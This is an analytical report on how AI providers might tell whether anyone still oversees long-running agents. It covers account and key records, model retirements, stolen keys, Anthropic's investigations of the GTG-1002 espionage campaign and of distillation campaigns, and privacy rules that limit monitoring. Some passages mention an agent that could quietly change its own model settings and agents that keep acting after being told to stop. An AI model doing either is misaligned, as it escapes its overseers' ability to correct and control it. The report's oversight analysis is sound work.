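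### The provider's view of a timer

Unlike someone watching Moltbook from outside, a provider sees the heartbeats that don't lead to a post. The agent that posts at one wake in eight looks almost random to an outsider, but the provider receives at least one request at every wake. Once the provider groups the requests by wake, the coefficient is close to 0. A timing test would therefore work much better on a provider's logs than on Moltbook, at least for agents on computers that stay on.

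But it would find the timer, which forgotten and useful jobs share. The Moltbook data add more direct evidence that many timed agents have owners. If the reset required a person, at least a quarter of the agents that the test classified as autonomous had a person behind them. If the same proportion holds for the fourteen-day class, a provider that had suspended all 1,510 agents as ownerless in January would have been wrong about at least 370 of them.

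A provider could learn more from the reset than from the timing of agents' activity. If 10,000 of its customers' agents had used Moltbook, the provider would have seen their logins fail after the reset, just as it would if an inbox password had expired. It could then have watched which agents' logins started working again, and when. A recovered login meant that somebody was looking after the agent that week. The provider could also have compared regular agents with irregular ones, using only their timing from before the shutdown to avoid the problem of the long gap.

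The agents whose errors continued would be harder to interpret. Some would have no owner, and others would belong to people who had tired of Moltbook. The provider could partly separate these groups by checking whether anyone had changed the rest of the agent's work, for instance by taking Moltbook off its checklist. An attentive owner might well do that, because otherwise they would keep paying for the agent's failed logins every half hour.

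## What keys, account records and investigations reveal

Payments are part of the account record, which a provider keeps apart from the traffic. A harness can send the same requests for years without anyone's help, but somebody normally has to create the key, add a payment card and log in to the console, the website where a customer manages keys, limits and billing. These events are better evidence of an operator than anything in the prompts. (Replacing an expired card is weaker evidence than it seems, because card networks can pass the new card's details to a merchant automatically.)

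### What the record holds

A customer's administrator can look up each key's name, status, creation date, creator, expiry date and principal (the identity the key acts as), according to Anthropic's *List API Keys*. The principal can be a person or a service account, which belongs to software. The creator can be blank, as on some older keys, and a key may have no expiry date. Anthropic's *Admin API* adds a scope, which shows whether the key works in one workspace (a subdivision of the account) or across the organisation. The listing doesn't show when a key was last used, but Anthropic can work that out from its serving logs.

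OpenAI's audit log records successful and failed logins, the creation, updating and deletion of keys, and changes to rate limits. It also records whether a change came from a login session or an API key, and whether that key belonged to a user or a service account. This helps a provider judge whether a person made the change, because someone who raises a limit during a login session was probably at a screen, while a script can do the same with a key.

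Spending limits also leave a record. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able to set a hard monthly cap since July 2026, and requests fail once spending reaches it. If an agent hits its cap on the 20th of every month and starts again on the 1st, someone set the cap but no one has raised it since. The owner may be gone or may be satisfied with 20 days of work a month.

These records can have gaps. In February 2026, OpenAI was trying to restore missing audit log entries about keys, members and rate limits, and expected to recover only some of them from its remaining data. If an account's only change that year fell in such a gap, its log would show no changes for the year.

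The creator field is probably the most useful for finding ownerless agents, because it lets the provider check whether the person who made the key still belongs to the organisation. At Anthropic, what happens to a key when that person leaves depends on its type:

| Type of key | After the organisation removes the person who created it |
|---|---|
| Personal key | Stops working |
| Service account key | Keeps working until someone archives the service account |
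| Workspace key | Keeps working (except in the Claude Code workspace) |

An agent with a workspace key can therefore keep running after the employee who set it up leaves. Anthropic could list all active keys whose creators have left, and that list should contain more ownerless agents than a random sample of keys. It would also contain many well-run products, since companies use service accounts so that software keeps running when staff change. The removal of a departed employee from the account is also a sign that somebody, or at least some personnel software, still administers it.

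The creator field doesn't help when an account has only one member. If the freelance programmer dies, nobody removes them from the account, so the record still lists the key's creator as a current member.

### Old keys

People call a key "stale" in at least three different situations, and only one of them fits an ownerless agent:

| What the record shows | Ordinary explanation | Worrying explanation |
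|---|---|---|
| An old key with no recent use | A finished project or a spare key | Someone could steal it unnoticed |
| An old key in steady use | A stable product | An ownerless agent |
| An old key whose use suddenly changes | A new project on an existing key | Someone has stolen it |

A provider that searched only for unused keys would miss every ownerless agent that is still running, because a running agent uses its key. Steady use is consistent with an ownerless agent, but also with a product that works well. A company whose invoice sorter has worked for three years has little reason to change its key.

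Expiry dates on API keys could help show whether a person is still behind the traffic. Anthropic's customers have to create keys in the console, because its Admin API can rename or deactivate a key but can't create one. If a key expires and a new one takes over its work, somebody has probably logged in. A provider that made every key expire after a year would get this sign once a year from each remaining owner, but it would also interrupt the work of every customer who missed the reminder.

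A provider that treated key rotation as a sign of human maintenance would be misled by software that doesn't use long-lived keys. Anthropic, for example, offers Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through a system the customer already runs and receives a short-lived token. When the token expires, the program fetches another, so credentials can change every hour without anyone's involvement after the initial setup.

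### Accounts that nobody logs in to

If a larger customer's agents send requests every day but nobody has opened the console in a year, that is only weak evidence that no human remains. Mistral's *Admin API overview* describes how programs can rotate keys, add users, set spending limits and retrieve audit logs. A team that manages its account this way may have several engineers working on the account and no reason to open the console.

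Cloud resellers make the console even less informative. Anthropic's functions for managing members and API keys aren't available on the AWS version of its platform, and a customer who signs in through AWS every day may never log in to Anthropic's console.

Missing logins are stronger evidence that no human remains when the account is small, because small accounts may not be able to manage keys through an API. Mistral restricts its Admin API to enterprise plans, and Anthropic doesn't offer its Admin API to individual accounts. A freelance programmer who wants to replace a key therefore has to visit the console. But someone whose agent works and whose payments go through may not want to change anything. The provider would do better to compare the account with its own past. By the silence formula, a gap is much stronger evidence if the user used to log in twice a week than if they logged in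 once a year.

Logins have the same weakness as typed text on a pooled account. A finance employee who logs in every month to download the invoice may not know what any of the company's 300 keys is for.

### When a model retires

Providers regularly retire old models, and each retirement is an unplanned test of whether anyone maintains the agents that use them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers with active deployments at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model retires, after which requests for it fail. OpenAI also emails affected customers before shutting a model down. Unless someone maintaining the agent changes the model name in its settings, it keeps requesting the old model and receiving errors.

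Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* tells users of the automation service that Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were to be retired that day, and that any automation naming either model would fail until somebody chose a replacement. If the freelance programmer's agent had named Claude Sonnet 4 and kept running on schedule, Anthropic would have received more than 4,000 failed requests from it by the middle of September.

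For a model provider, retiring a model is in some ways a better test than Moltbook's reset, because the errors occur in the provider's own system and it knows whom it warned and when. An owner could ignore the reset after losing interest in one website, but an agent that depends on a retired model can't do anything, including repair itself, until its settings change. An agent could, however, switch models before the retirement. The freelance programmer's agent watches an inbox, so if it had permission to edit its own settings, it might have read the retirement notice and switched without anyone knowing.

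Suppose 100,000 keys are using a model when its retirement notice goes out. Three months after the retirement date, 97,000 have moved to another model, 600 are still requesting the old one, and 2,400 have stopped sending requests. Owners have presumably moved most of the 97,000. The 600 have no owner who has both noticed the failure and cared enough to fix it. For the 2,400, an owner may have switched the agent off, or the harness may have stopped retrying after repeated errors. If no ownerless agent changed models by itself, at most 3% of the keys belonged to ownerless agents.

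That condition is doubtful, because several things can change the model without the owner:

- **Aliases.** Some model names point to a dated version that the provider chooses. In a reply to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* of 2026, a developer complained that the list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the dated version behind it. If a provider points an alias to a newer model, every agent that uses the alias passes the test.
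- **Automatic upgrades.** Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud mentions upgrades of models to newer versions. These could keep a forgotten application running.
- **Harnesses and routers.** An update to a harness can replace a retired model name in its default settings, and a router can send the request to a different model.

Retirement notices list dates and replacement models, but not how many keys kept calling the old name. A provider could count these keys from its error logs. Despite the complications, the counts would probably be a better guide to the share of ownerless agents than any timing statistic, especially if the provider also phoned a sample of the 600.

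Retiring a model also stops the agents it exposes, because their requests fail. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so an agent set to use either one could run for about 13 months at most before someone had to change it. Ownerless agents that last many years would mostly be those kept up to date by something other than an owner.

### Leaked and stolen keys

If a key starts working again after weeks of errors, the owner may have come back, or somebody else may have found the key. Keys leak when developers leave them in places others can read, such as public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the leaked passwords, API keys and other secrets that the security company confirmed as valid in 2022 were still valid in January 2026.

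Secrets leaked more recently are more likely to still work. GitGuardian found 66% of the secrets from 2023 still valid, 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025. Most owners who revoke a leaked secret therefore seem to do so fairly soon. In January 2025, GitGuardian had found nearly 70% of the secrets from 2022 still valid, so fewer than one in ten of these stopped working over the following year.

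These figures cover secrets of every kind, and AI keys may not follow the same pattern. They also measure whether a secret would work, not whether anyone uses it. A valid leaked key doesn't imply a missing owner. GitGuardian reports that teams avoid replacing keys for fear of breaking running systems, so many of these keys may belong to people who know what depends on them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. It also describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The campaign's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. Anthropic notes that a stolen key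 can be resold, lets the thief use computing without paying for it, and makes the activity appear to come from the key's owner.

A stolen key breaks the assumption that signs of a human on an account point to its operator. Suppose someone steals the freelance programmer's key in July. New instructions appear in the prompts at irregular times, with long pauses for thought. A classifier would correctly detect a person, and a model that tracks the time since the last human activity would start counting again from zero. Yet the inbox agent still runs every half hour, and its owner is still gone. The provider would need to separate the two streams of requests and treat the new one as evidence only about the thief.

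A theft may also last longer if the agent has no owner, because there is nobody to notice on the bill that spending has doubled and revoke the key. It could still end early if a prepaid balance runs out. So when the activity on an old key changes, the provider shouldn't take that as a sign that the owner is still there. Messaging the account's billing contact would be a better test, since a thief would probably have the key but not access to the contact's email.

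### What investigators learned about GTG-1002

An investigator can combine evidence that automated tests use separately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them.

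Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases the estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is faster than anyone could type them. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggested to Anthropic that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a reader.

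The people made the important decisions. They chose the targets, and they approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided:

| Task | Claude's work | Human work | What the people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
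| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | Reviewed the findings and approved what to take |

People account for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, depending on which ends of the ranges are paired. This is mostly below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20%, so "effort" presumably means something other than time. Anthropic doesn't define "effort" or explain how it derived a percentage from activity patterns. The estimate is best read as an informed judgement that people did a small part of the work.

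For a provider trying to identify agents whose owners are gone, how people and agents divide the work matters more than the exact percentage. GTG-1002 would look like an unattended pipeline by request rate alone, although people approved each major step. AI News reports four to six critical human decisions per campaign. If a campaign makes 5,000 requests and people make five decisions, only one request in a thousand contains a new decision. A provider could examine hundreds of the account's requests without finding one.

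The investigators had unusually good access. The group was using Anthropic's own harness, and the investigators could follow its work across sessions that lasted several days. They also used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Even so, they could see only what passed through Claude. Anthropic says only that evidence suggests the group later handed its access to other teams. Those teams' work would not appear in these accounts unless they also used Claude.

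The September 2026 report describes cases with even less human involvement. A group that Anthropic places in the Chinese city of Changsha ran thirteen agents on a schedule to collect documents from websites without human involvement. Some of the group's other work continued while its operators were away. Anthropic still identified two of the operators as undergraduates and learned that one was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations. In a Russian espionage case, scheduled jobs copied data from victims' cloud storage with no human involved, and the person behind the wider operation stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions.

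In both cases, the agents ran with no human in the loop but still had owners. A single edited instruction may be enough for an investigator to show that an operator exists. In Anthropic's cases, investigators found people, so the cases don't establish how well the same methods would work when there is nobody to find.

### Twenty-four thousand accounts, three companies

Investigators can also learn more by comparing accounts than by reading them one at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly with Claude:

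| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata leading to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

The three campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, with an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of them could have looked like small customers. Anthropic detected the campaigns by using internet addresses and other metadata to connect the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. These are Anthropic's conclusions about its competitors, drawn from records that outsiders can't inspect.

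The MiniMax case includes a clear sign of human involvement. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the reverse of the retirement test, since somebody appears to have been watching for new models and updated the software. But a few engineers could have made the change for thousands of accounts, so the provider can tell that someone is running the campaign but not how many people are involved.

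Some of the signs of human activity in these accounts came from people who had nothing to do with running them. According to the September 2026 report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says these customers believed they were using Kimi, Moonshot's model. They wrote real questions, but they couldn't have stopped the forwarding software or known that the accounts existed. They were in the same position as the visitors to the dissolved company's chatbot, except that someone was still running this operation.

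The same report describes an even larger campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A quick response to a ban suggests someone is paying attention, though software can also switch accounts when one stops working. This would be hard to use as a test for ownerless agents, because the provider would have to block customers to see whether they respond.

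### Why every key can't have an investigator

The distillation investigations covered many accounts at once because each group of accounts had a common operator. Once Anthropic understood what linked the accounts, it could apply a single finding to thousands of them. Ownerless agents have no such link. One may belong to a programmer who forgot it and another to a company that dissolved, so tracing the first doesn't help a provider trace the second. The number of accounts in the distillation cases is therefore not good evidence that a provider could investigate all of its customers.

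Case-by-case work is much slower. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, about 16 a week. It had found them through automated safeguards and investigations, and it wrote a summary of each one's activity. It must have examined more accounts than it banned, so 832 isn't the limit of its capacity. But the hypothetical detector for ownerless agents, applied to a million keys, flagged 54,250. At one hour per flag, one person working full-time would need about 27 years to check them, and would spend most of that time on false alarms.

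Investigators also need a reason to start. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because a sustained attack eventually triggered its detection systems. An agent that reads an inbox and writes notes that nobody reads does nothing to trigger them. Once an agent causes enough harm to attract an investigator, the provider has a reason to stop it whether or not it has an owner.

The most practical alternative is to ask account holders to verify their identity. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require this of users and ban accounts that don't comply. A provider could ask the same of anyone who has an old key with steady traffic and hasn't logged in for a long time. This would scale far better than an investigation, and a failed check would be fairly strong evidence that nobody is looking after the account. But passing it would show only that the account holder is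 alive and reachable. The freelance programmer could verify their identity in a few minutes without remembering the agent, unless the provider also told them which key was still in use and how much it had cost since March.

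## What privacy commitments let a provider look at

A provider can use its billing records to tell the programmer which key is still running and what it has cost, without reading any prompts. It would have to read the prompts to say what the agent has been doing since March. Contracts and data protection law limit how long providers keep prompts, who may read them and for what purpose.

### Thirty days of prompts

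By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as classifier results. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, except when a feature stores data longer or Anthropic needs the data to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. It may often keep less than that, since its *API and data retention* says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default for most models. If its safety systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the content for up to two years.

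A provider that keeps prompts for only 30 days can't tell how long a silence has lasted beyond that. Suppose an owner normally types an instruction once a week, and owners leave at the earlier rate of 0.01 a week. The silence formula gives a probability of 0.57 that the owner remains if the last instruction came 30 days ago, and under 0.01 if it came six months ago. In both cases the provider sees only a month in which nobody typed.

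Some features keep content much longer. OpenAI's Conversations API stores conversations, and Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores session transcripts, until the customer deletes them. If an agent used either feature and its owner was gone, the owner wouldn't be there to delete the record, so it would go back to the agent's first day. The provider could in principle find the last instruction a person typed, if its agreement with the customer allowed it to look.

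### What zero data retention switches off

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse monitoring logs and ignores any instruction in a request to store the response, while Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after it has answered. Both companies make exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material. Zero retention also doesn't cover features that have to store data. Anthropic lets zero-retention customers send a batch of requests for later processing, but it keeps the batch for 29 days.

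OpenAI has to approve customers for zero retention, and Anthropic's customers have to ask its sales team. So the freelance programmer would probably be on standard terms. Zero retention matters more for agents that employees of banks, hospitals and law firms have forgotten.

Automated checks continue under zero retention. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy, so it already runs a system that processes a prompt, discards the text and keeps a classification.

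Zero retention also leaves account records in place, because it covers only customer content. In its rules on where it stores data, OpenAI separates that content from "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics and billing information. System data also includes the schema for structured outputs, in which a customer specifies the format of the model's answers. If an agent's schema gains a field, somebody has probably been working on the agent, or an update to the harness has changed the schema. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use, so an agent that wakes every half hour would keep its schema cached for as long as it ran.

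### New terms for the most capable models

Anthropic tightened its terms on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The new terms apply to the models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which by November also included versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days by default, and zero retention is not normally available. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

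OpenAI responded to the same problem differently. On 19 August, its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches.

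The contrast has since narrowed. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until that system was ready. As of November, OpenAI's terms let it withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. One replacement, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. OpenAI limits this option to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

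These changes probably do little to help find forgotten agents. An agent set up in January 2026 calls a model that existed then, so the June rules don't apply to it unless something has since changed which model it calls.

The rules create a new sign that a human is present, though. If an organisation with zero retention wants to use Fable, somebody has to turn on 30-day retention for a workspace in Anthropic's console. Amazon's Bedrock likewise requires a settings change and returns the time of the latest one. A script can change the Bedrock setting, but a forgotten agent is unlikely to do it on its own.

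### Prompts sold through a cloud company

Whether a model's developer sees a prompt depends on which of a cloud company's products the customer buys. Amazon sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the content as it does for its own API, and through Bedrock, where AWS handles it.

Bedrock's data-sharing rules changed twice in 2026. Previously, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS neither stored prompts and outputs nor shared them with model developers, who had no access to the accounts in which their models ran. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review. By late November, AWS had stopped this sharing,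 and its *Data retention* describes the sharing mode as a legacy setting that no longer shares data. AWS now keeps Fable traffic itself and may review it.

The table compares routes under the terms of late 2026. The data processor is the company that handles the content on the customer's behalf.

| Model and route | How long prompts last | Data processor | Does the developer receive the content? |
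|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude API, most models | Up to 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Claude API or Claude Platform on AWS, Fable | At least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Microsoft Foundry (on Azure), Fable | At least 30 days | Anthropic | Yes |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Fable | At least 30 days | Google | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable | Up to 30 days | AWS | No |
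| Amazon Bedrock, earlier Claude models | Not kept | AWS | No |
| Amazon Bedrock, most OpenAI models | Up to 30 days, if a classifier flags them | AWS | No |

The Fable rows give the default terms and do not include the temporary zero retention for eligible customers. On Bedrock, that exception lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The Google row applies to Google-managed Claude.

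Anthropic can't search for ownerless agents by reading prompts sent to Claude on Bedrock, so AWS would have to do it. AWS is better placed to do this because it also holds the account records.

AWS has a check that many ownerless accounts would fail. If it detects a possible violation of its terms, it may email the account holder to ask about their use of Bedrock, and it may suspend access if nobody replies. But AWS does this only when it suspects a violation, and running an agent that reads an inbox every half hour isn't a violation.

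### Whose purpose it is

European law makes the same distinction between stopping abuse and checking whether any human remains. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data (Article 4(7)), and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf (Article 4(8)). With API content, the customer is usually the controller and the provider the processor. OpenAI (2025) takes on the processor role in the data processing addendum to its contracts, in force since 1 January 2026, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* uses the GDPR's definitions.

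A processor may use the data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise (Article 28(3)(a)). OpenAI promises to process customers' personal data only to deliver its services. No customer has asked OpenAI to work out whether the people behind its agents are still alive. If a provider did this for its own reasons, the law would treat it as a controller for that work (Article 28(10)). It would then need several things that it doesn't need as a processor:

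- A specific purpose that it has told people about, and that is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data (Articles 5(1)(b), 6(4), 13 and 14).
- A legal basis. The likeliest is a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh (Article 6(1)(f)).
- A way for people to object (Article 21).
- Human involvement in some decisions. A person has the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with some exceptions (Article 22). Suspending the key on which a freelancer's income depends might count.

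A provider that used someone's logins to estimate whether they are still around would probably also be profiling them, which the GDPR defines as automated evaluation of personal aspects such as behaviour (Article 4(4)). The prompts contain other people's data as well. To learn about the freelance programmer from the agent's traffic, a provider would have to process emails from clients who have no relationship with that provider.

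The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, although member states can make their own rules (Recital 27). This doesn't help the provider much, because it would need to know the programmer was dead before relying on the exemption.

Providers have a firmer basis for security work. Recital 49 recognises a legitimate interest in processing that is strictly necessary for network and information security, and providers' terms allow monitoring to enforce their policies. Anthropic's new safeguards check for stolen credentials, and OpenAI's examples of risks that develop over time include an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. A search for ownerless agents overlaps with these aims when an agent causes harm or a thief takes over its key. A provider could investigate such cases under its existing terms, but a general search would start with accounts not involved in any wrongdoing.

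American law can also limit the search. Where California's privacy act applies, OpenAI's addendum bars the company from combining customers' personal data with data from its own dealings with individuals, except as the act permits. Matching names in prompts against console logins would combine data in this way.

Account data is easier to use because the provider is normally the controller for its own billing and login records, so it can use them without stepping outside a customer's instructions. The rules on purpose and legal basis still apply, but writing to a customer about a key they are paying for is ordinary account administration.

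### Which signals survive

The next table combines these arrangements with the signals from earlier sections. "Lasting" means a company can normally keep the signal for months, and "passing" means the signal exists only while the company handles the request or shortly afterwards. The router column applies to routers that have a standard contract with the provider.

| Signal | Standard API | Zero retention | Cloud resale (Bedrock) | Router | Confidential computing |
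|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival times | Lasting | Lasting | Lasting, AWS only | Lasting, but pooled | Lasting |
| Token counts | Lasting | Lasting | Lasting, AWS only | Lasting, but pooled | Lasting, if they set the price |
| Prompt hashes | 30 days | Passing | 30 days at most, AWS only | 30 days, pooled | Hidden unless released |
| Role structure | 30 days | Passing | 30 days at most, AWS only | 30 days, pooled | Hidden unless released |
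| Prompt content | 30 days | Passing | 30 days at most, AWS only | 30 days, pooled | Hidden |
| Key and login records | Lasting | Lasting | Lasting, AWS only | Lasting, router only | Lasting |

In confidential computing, the hardware seals off the memory the model runs in, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. The customer's software first checks a signed statement of which program is running inside, then sends an encrypted prompt that only this program can decrypt. The operator still sees when each message arrives, roughly how big it is and which account pays. It learns more only if the program releases something, such as a token count for billing. Customers can see from the signed statement whether the program has changed, so a provider would find it hard to secretly add a test for whether a human is still behind the traffic.

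The rows for hashes and role structure are the least certain. Both come from the content but contain none of its words, and the terms rarely mention them. The clearest case is Anthropic's cache diagnostics, which compares a request with the one before it. Under zero retention, Anthropic briefly keeps a fingerprint of hashes and token-count estimates for this purpose. Keeping such fingerprints for a year would be technically simple but would go well beyond what Anthropic describes.

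Timing and billing records therefore survive nearly everywhere, although another company sometimes holds them. They show that an agent is running and that someone's money is paying for it. Content is better evidence of who an agent works for, but it disappears first. Without stored text, a provider can't draw a random sample of last month's tool calls and have a model judge them, as Anthropic did in its study of agent autonomy. It also can't rebuild sessions from hashed prompts once the hashes are gone, and it can't compare September's system prompt with March's under any arrangement in the table. A classifier can still read each request as it arrives, but nobody can check its classification against the text later.

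### Working hours, or one date a year

Metadata can reveal private facts even when it contains no prompts. If a consultant works alone with one key, and the provider can separate the requests she types from those sent by timers, a year of arrival times would show when she starts work, how late she stays up and when she takes holidays. A six-week gap followed by shorter days might suggest an illness, and a gap every week from Friday evening to Saturday evening might suggest a religion. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to data that reveals health or religious beliefs. A provider searching for missing owners would have to look for absences like these, so it would create a record that the consultant would not want it to have.

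If a provider added a "last human activity" column to its console, a company's managers could use it to monitor their staff, and a court could order the provider to hand over the data.

A provider needs very little data to check whether anything on an account has changed in the past year. It could take the most recent of a few dates, such as the last login, the last new key and the last change to a spending limit, and record only a yes or no for whether that date falls within the past 12 months. An agent that wakes every half hour does so 17,520 times a year, and the check would use no data from those wakes. Providers already record most of these dates for billing or security, so they would have to collect hardly any new data.

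With so little data, the test is slow and crude. If an owner gives a sign on average once a year, at random times, there is a 37% chance that they give none in a given year even though they are still there. A two-year window lowers the chance to 14%, but a forgotten agent can then run for two years before anyone asks about it. A failed check would justify writing to the customer but not suspending the key.

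The yearly check seems much easier to justify than a profile of anyone's activity. It fits the GDPR's rule that companies should use no more personal data than they need (Article 5(1)(c)), and it reveals nothing about the consultant's weekends. But it is nearly useless for a pooled account, since somebody at a large company will have logged in during the year.

### Storing an answer instead of the text

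A provider could get more from prompts without keeping them by computing a small result as each request arrives. One such design would record when an agent's instructions last changed:

1. The server takes the parts of the request that an operator usually controls, such as the system prompt, the tool definitions and the model's name.
2. It computes a hash of them using a secret number, so that an outsider who steals the list can't test guesses against it.
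3. It compares the result with the hash on file for that API key.
4. If they match, it stores nothing. If they differ, it replaces the old hash and records the current month.

The provider would store one short code and one month per key. A million of these records would take up about 40 megabytes. In September, the entry for the freelance programmer's agent might be "March", and the provider could learn more from that than from 30 days of full prompts.

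The design has several weaknesses. A harness that inserts the time into the system prompt would make a forgotten agent look newly edited at every request. Harness updates would have the same effect, but less often. If two agents shared a key, the entry would flip between two hashes unless the server kept both. If the programmer rewrote OpenClaw's checklist file, the hash would not change, because that file reaches the model as a tool result.

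The secret number also doesn't protect customers from the provider. OpenClaw's default wording is public, so the provider could hash a standard OpenClaw request and find every key that matches. Destroying the secret number each month would prevent this for old entries, but the provider could then no longer compare one month with the next.

A live classifier could produce a more informative result, such as an estimate of whether a person took part that day, but it would cost far more. At the price Tamkin and colleagues assumed in 2024, reading one 50,000-token prompt a week from each key would cost about 65 cents per key a year, while reading one at every half-hourly wake would cost about $219. Errors would also be harder to correct. If the provider later found that its classifier had misclassified clients' emails as the owner's instructions, it couldn't run a better one on text it had deleted.

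Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards avoid that problem by storing the text where the customer controls it. The provider's systems can then compare requests over time without its staff reading them. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer sees the details. It is for eligible enterprise and API customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but a customer who keeps the data in its own cloud account pays the cloud company for storage, reading, writing and transfers.

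Anthropic's version sends alerts directly to the customer. This would work well for an agent forgotten inside a bank, whose security team could find out which department had set it up. It would fail for a dissolved company or a dead freelancer, because the alert would go to a customer who is no longer there. Neither company's announcement lists ownerless agents among the things its system looks for.

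A provider could avoid most of the legal difficulty by making the search a setting that customers can turn on. Under OpenAI's addendum, a customer's choices in its configuration tools count as documented instructions. If an administrator turned on reports of agents that nobody seems to be looking after, OpenAI would be examining the content on the customer's behalf instead of for its own purposes. The freelance programmer would probably never have turned on such a setting. Large companies have more reason to use it, but they would also receive many reports about agents they meant to leave unattended.

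## Pipelines that are meant to run without people

Large companies leave many agents unattended on purpose, and providers sell several products for this. The simplest is batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Coding tools also have non-interactive modes. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* describes one that a script can start with the command "claude -p", for instance during CI/CD, the automatic testing and release of software. The Agent SDK gives Python and TypeScript programs the same tools and agent loop as Claude Code. Anthropic also hosts agents for API customers in its Managed Agents service.

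Consumer apps can also run tasks on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), subscribers could schedule recurring tasks in Claude's browser extension by November 2025. Anthropic promised, "Set it once and Claude handles it from there." In February 2026, it added recurring tasks to Cowork, its agent for office work. In October it opened a research preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent".

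Cowork originally ran on the user's own computer, so a forgotten task would have ended, at the latest, when the computer was discarded. In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, in beta, and scheduled tasks now run with no device online. This is the most important change for forgotten agents, because a task can now continue for as long as the subscription does.

Hosting also gives the provider evidence, which it lacks on the API, of whether anyone reads the output. Cowork saves sessions and files to the user's Claude account, so Anthropic could in principle tell whether anyone has opened the last 30 reports. But Cowork can also send email through a Microsoft 365 connector, and a manager who reads the report in her inbox would never open it in Claude.

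### What "automated" counts

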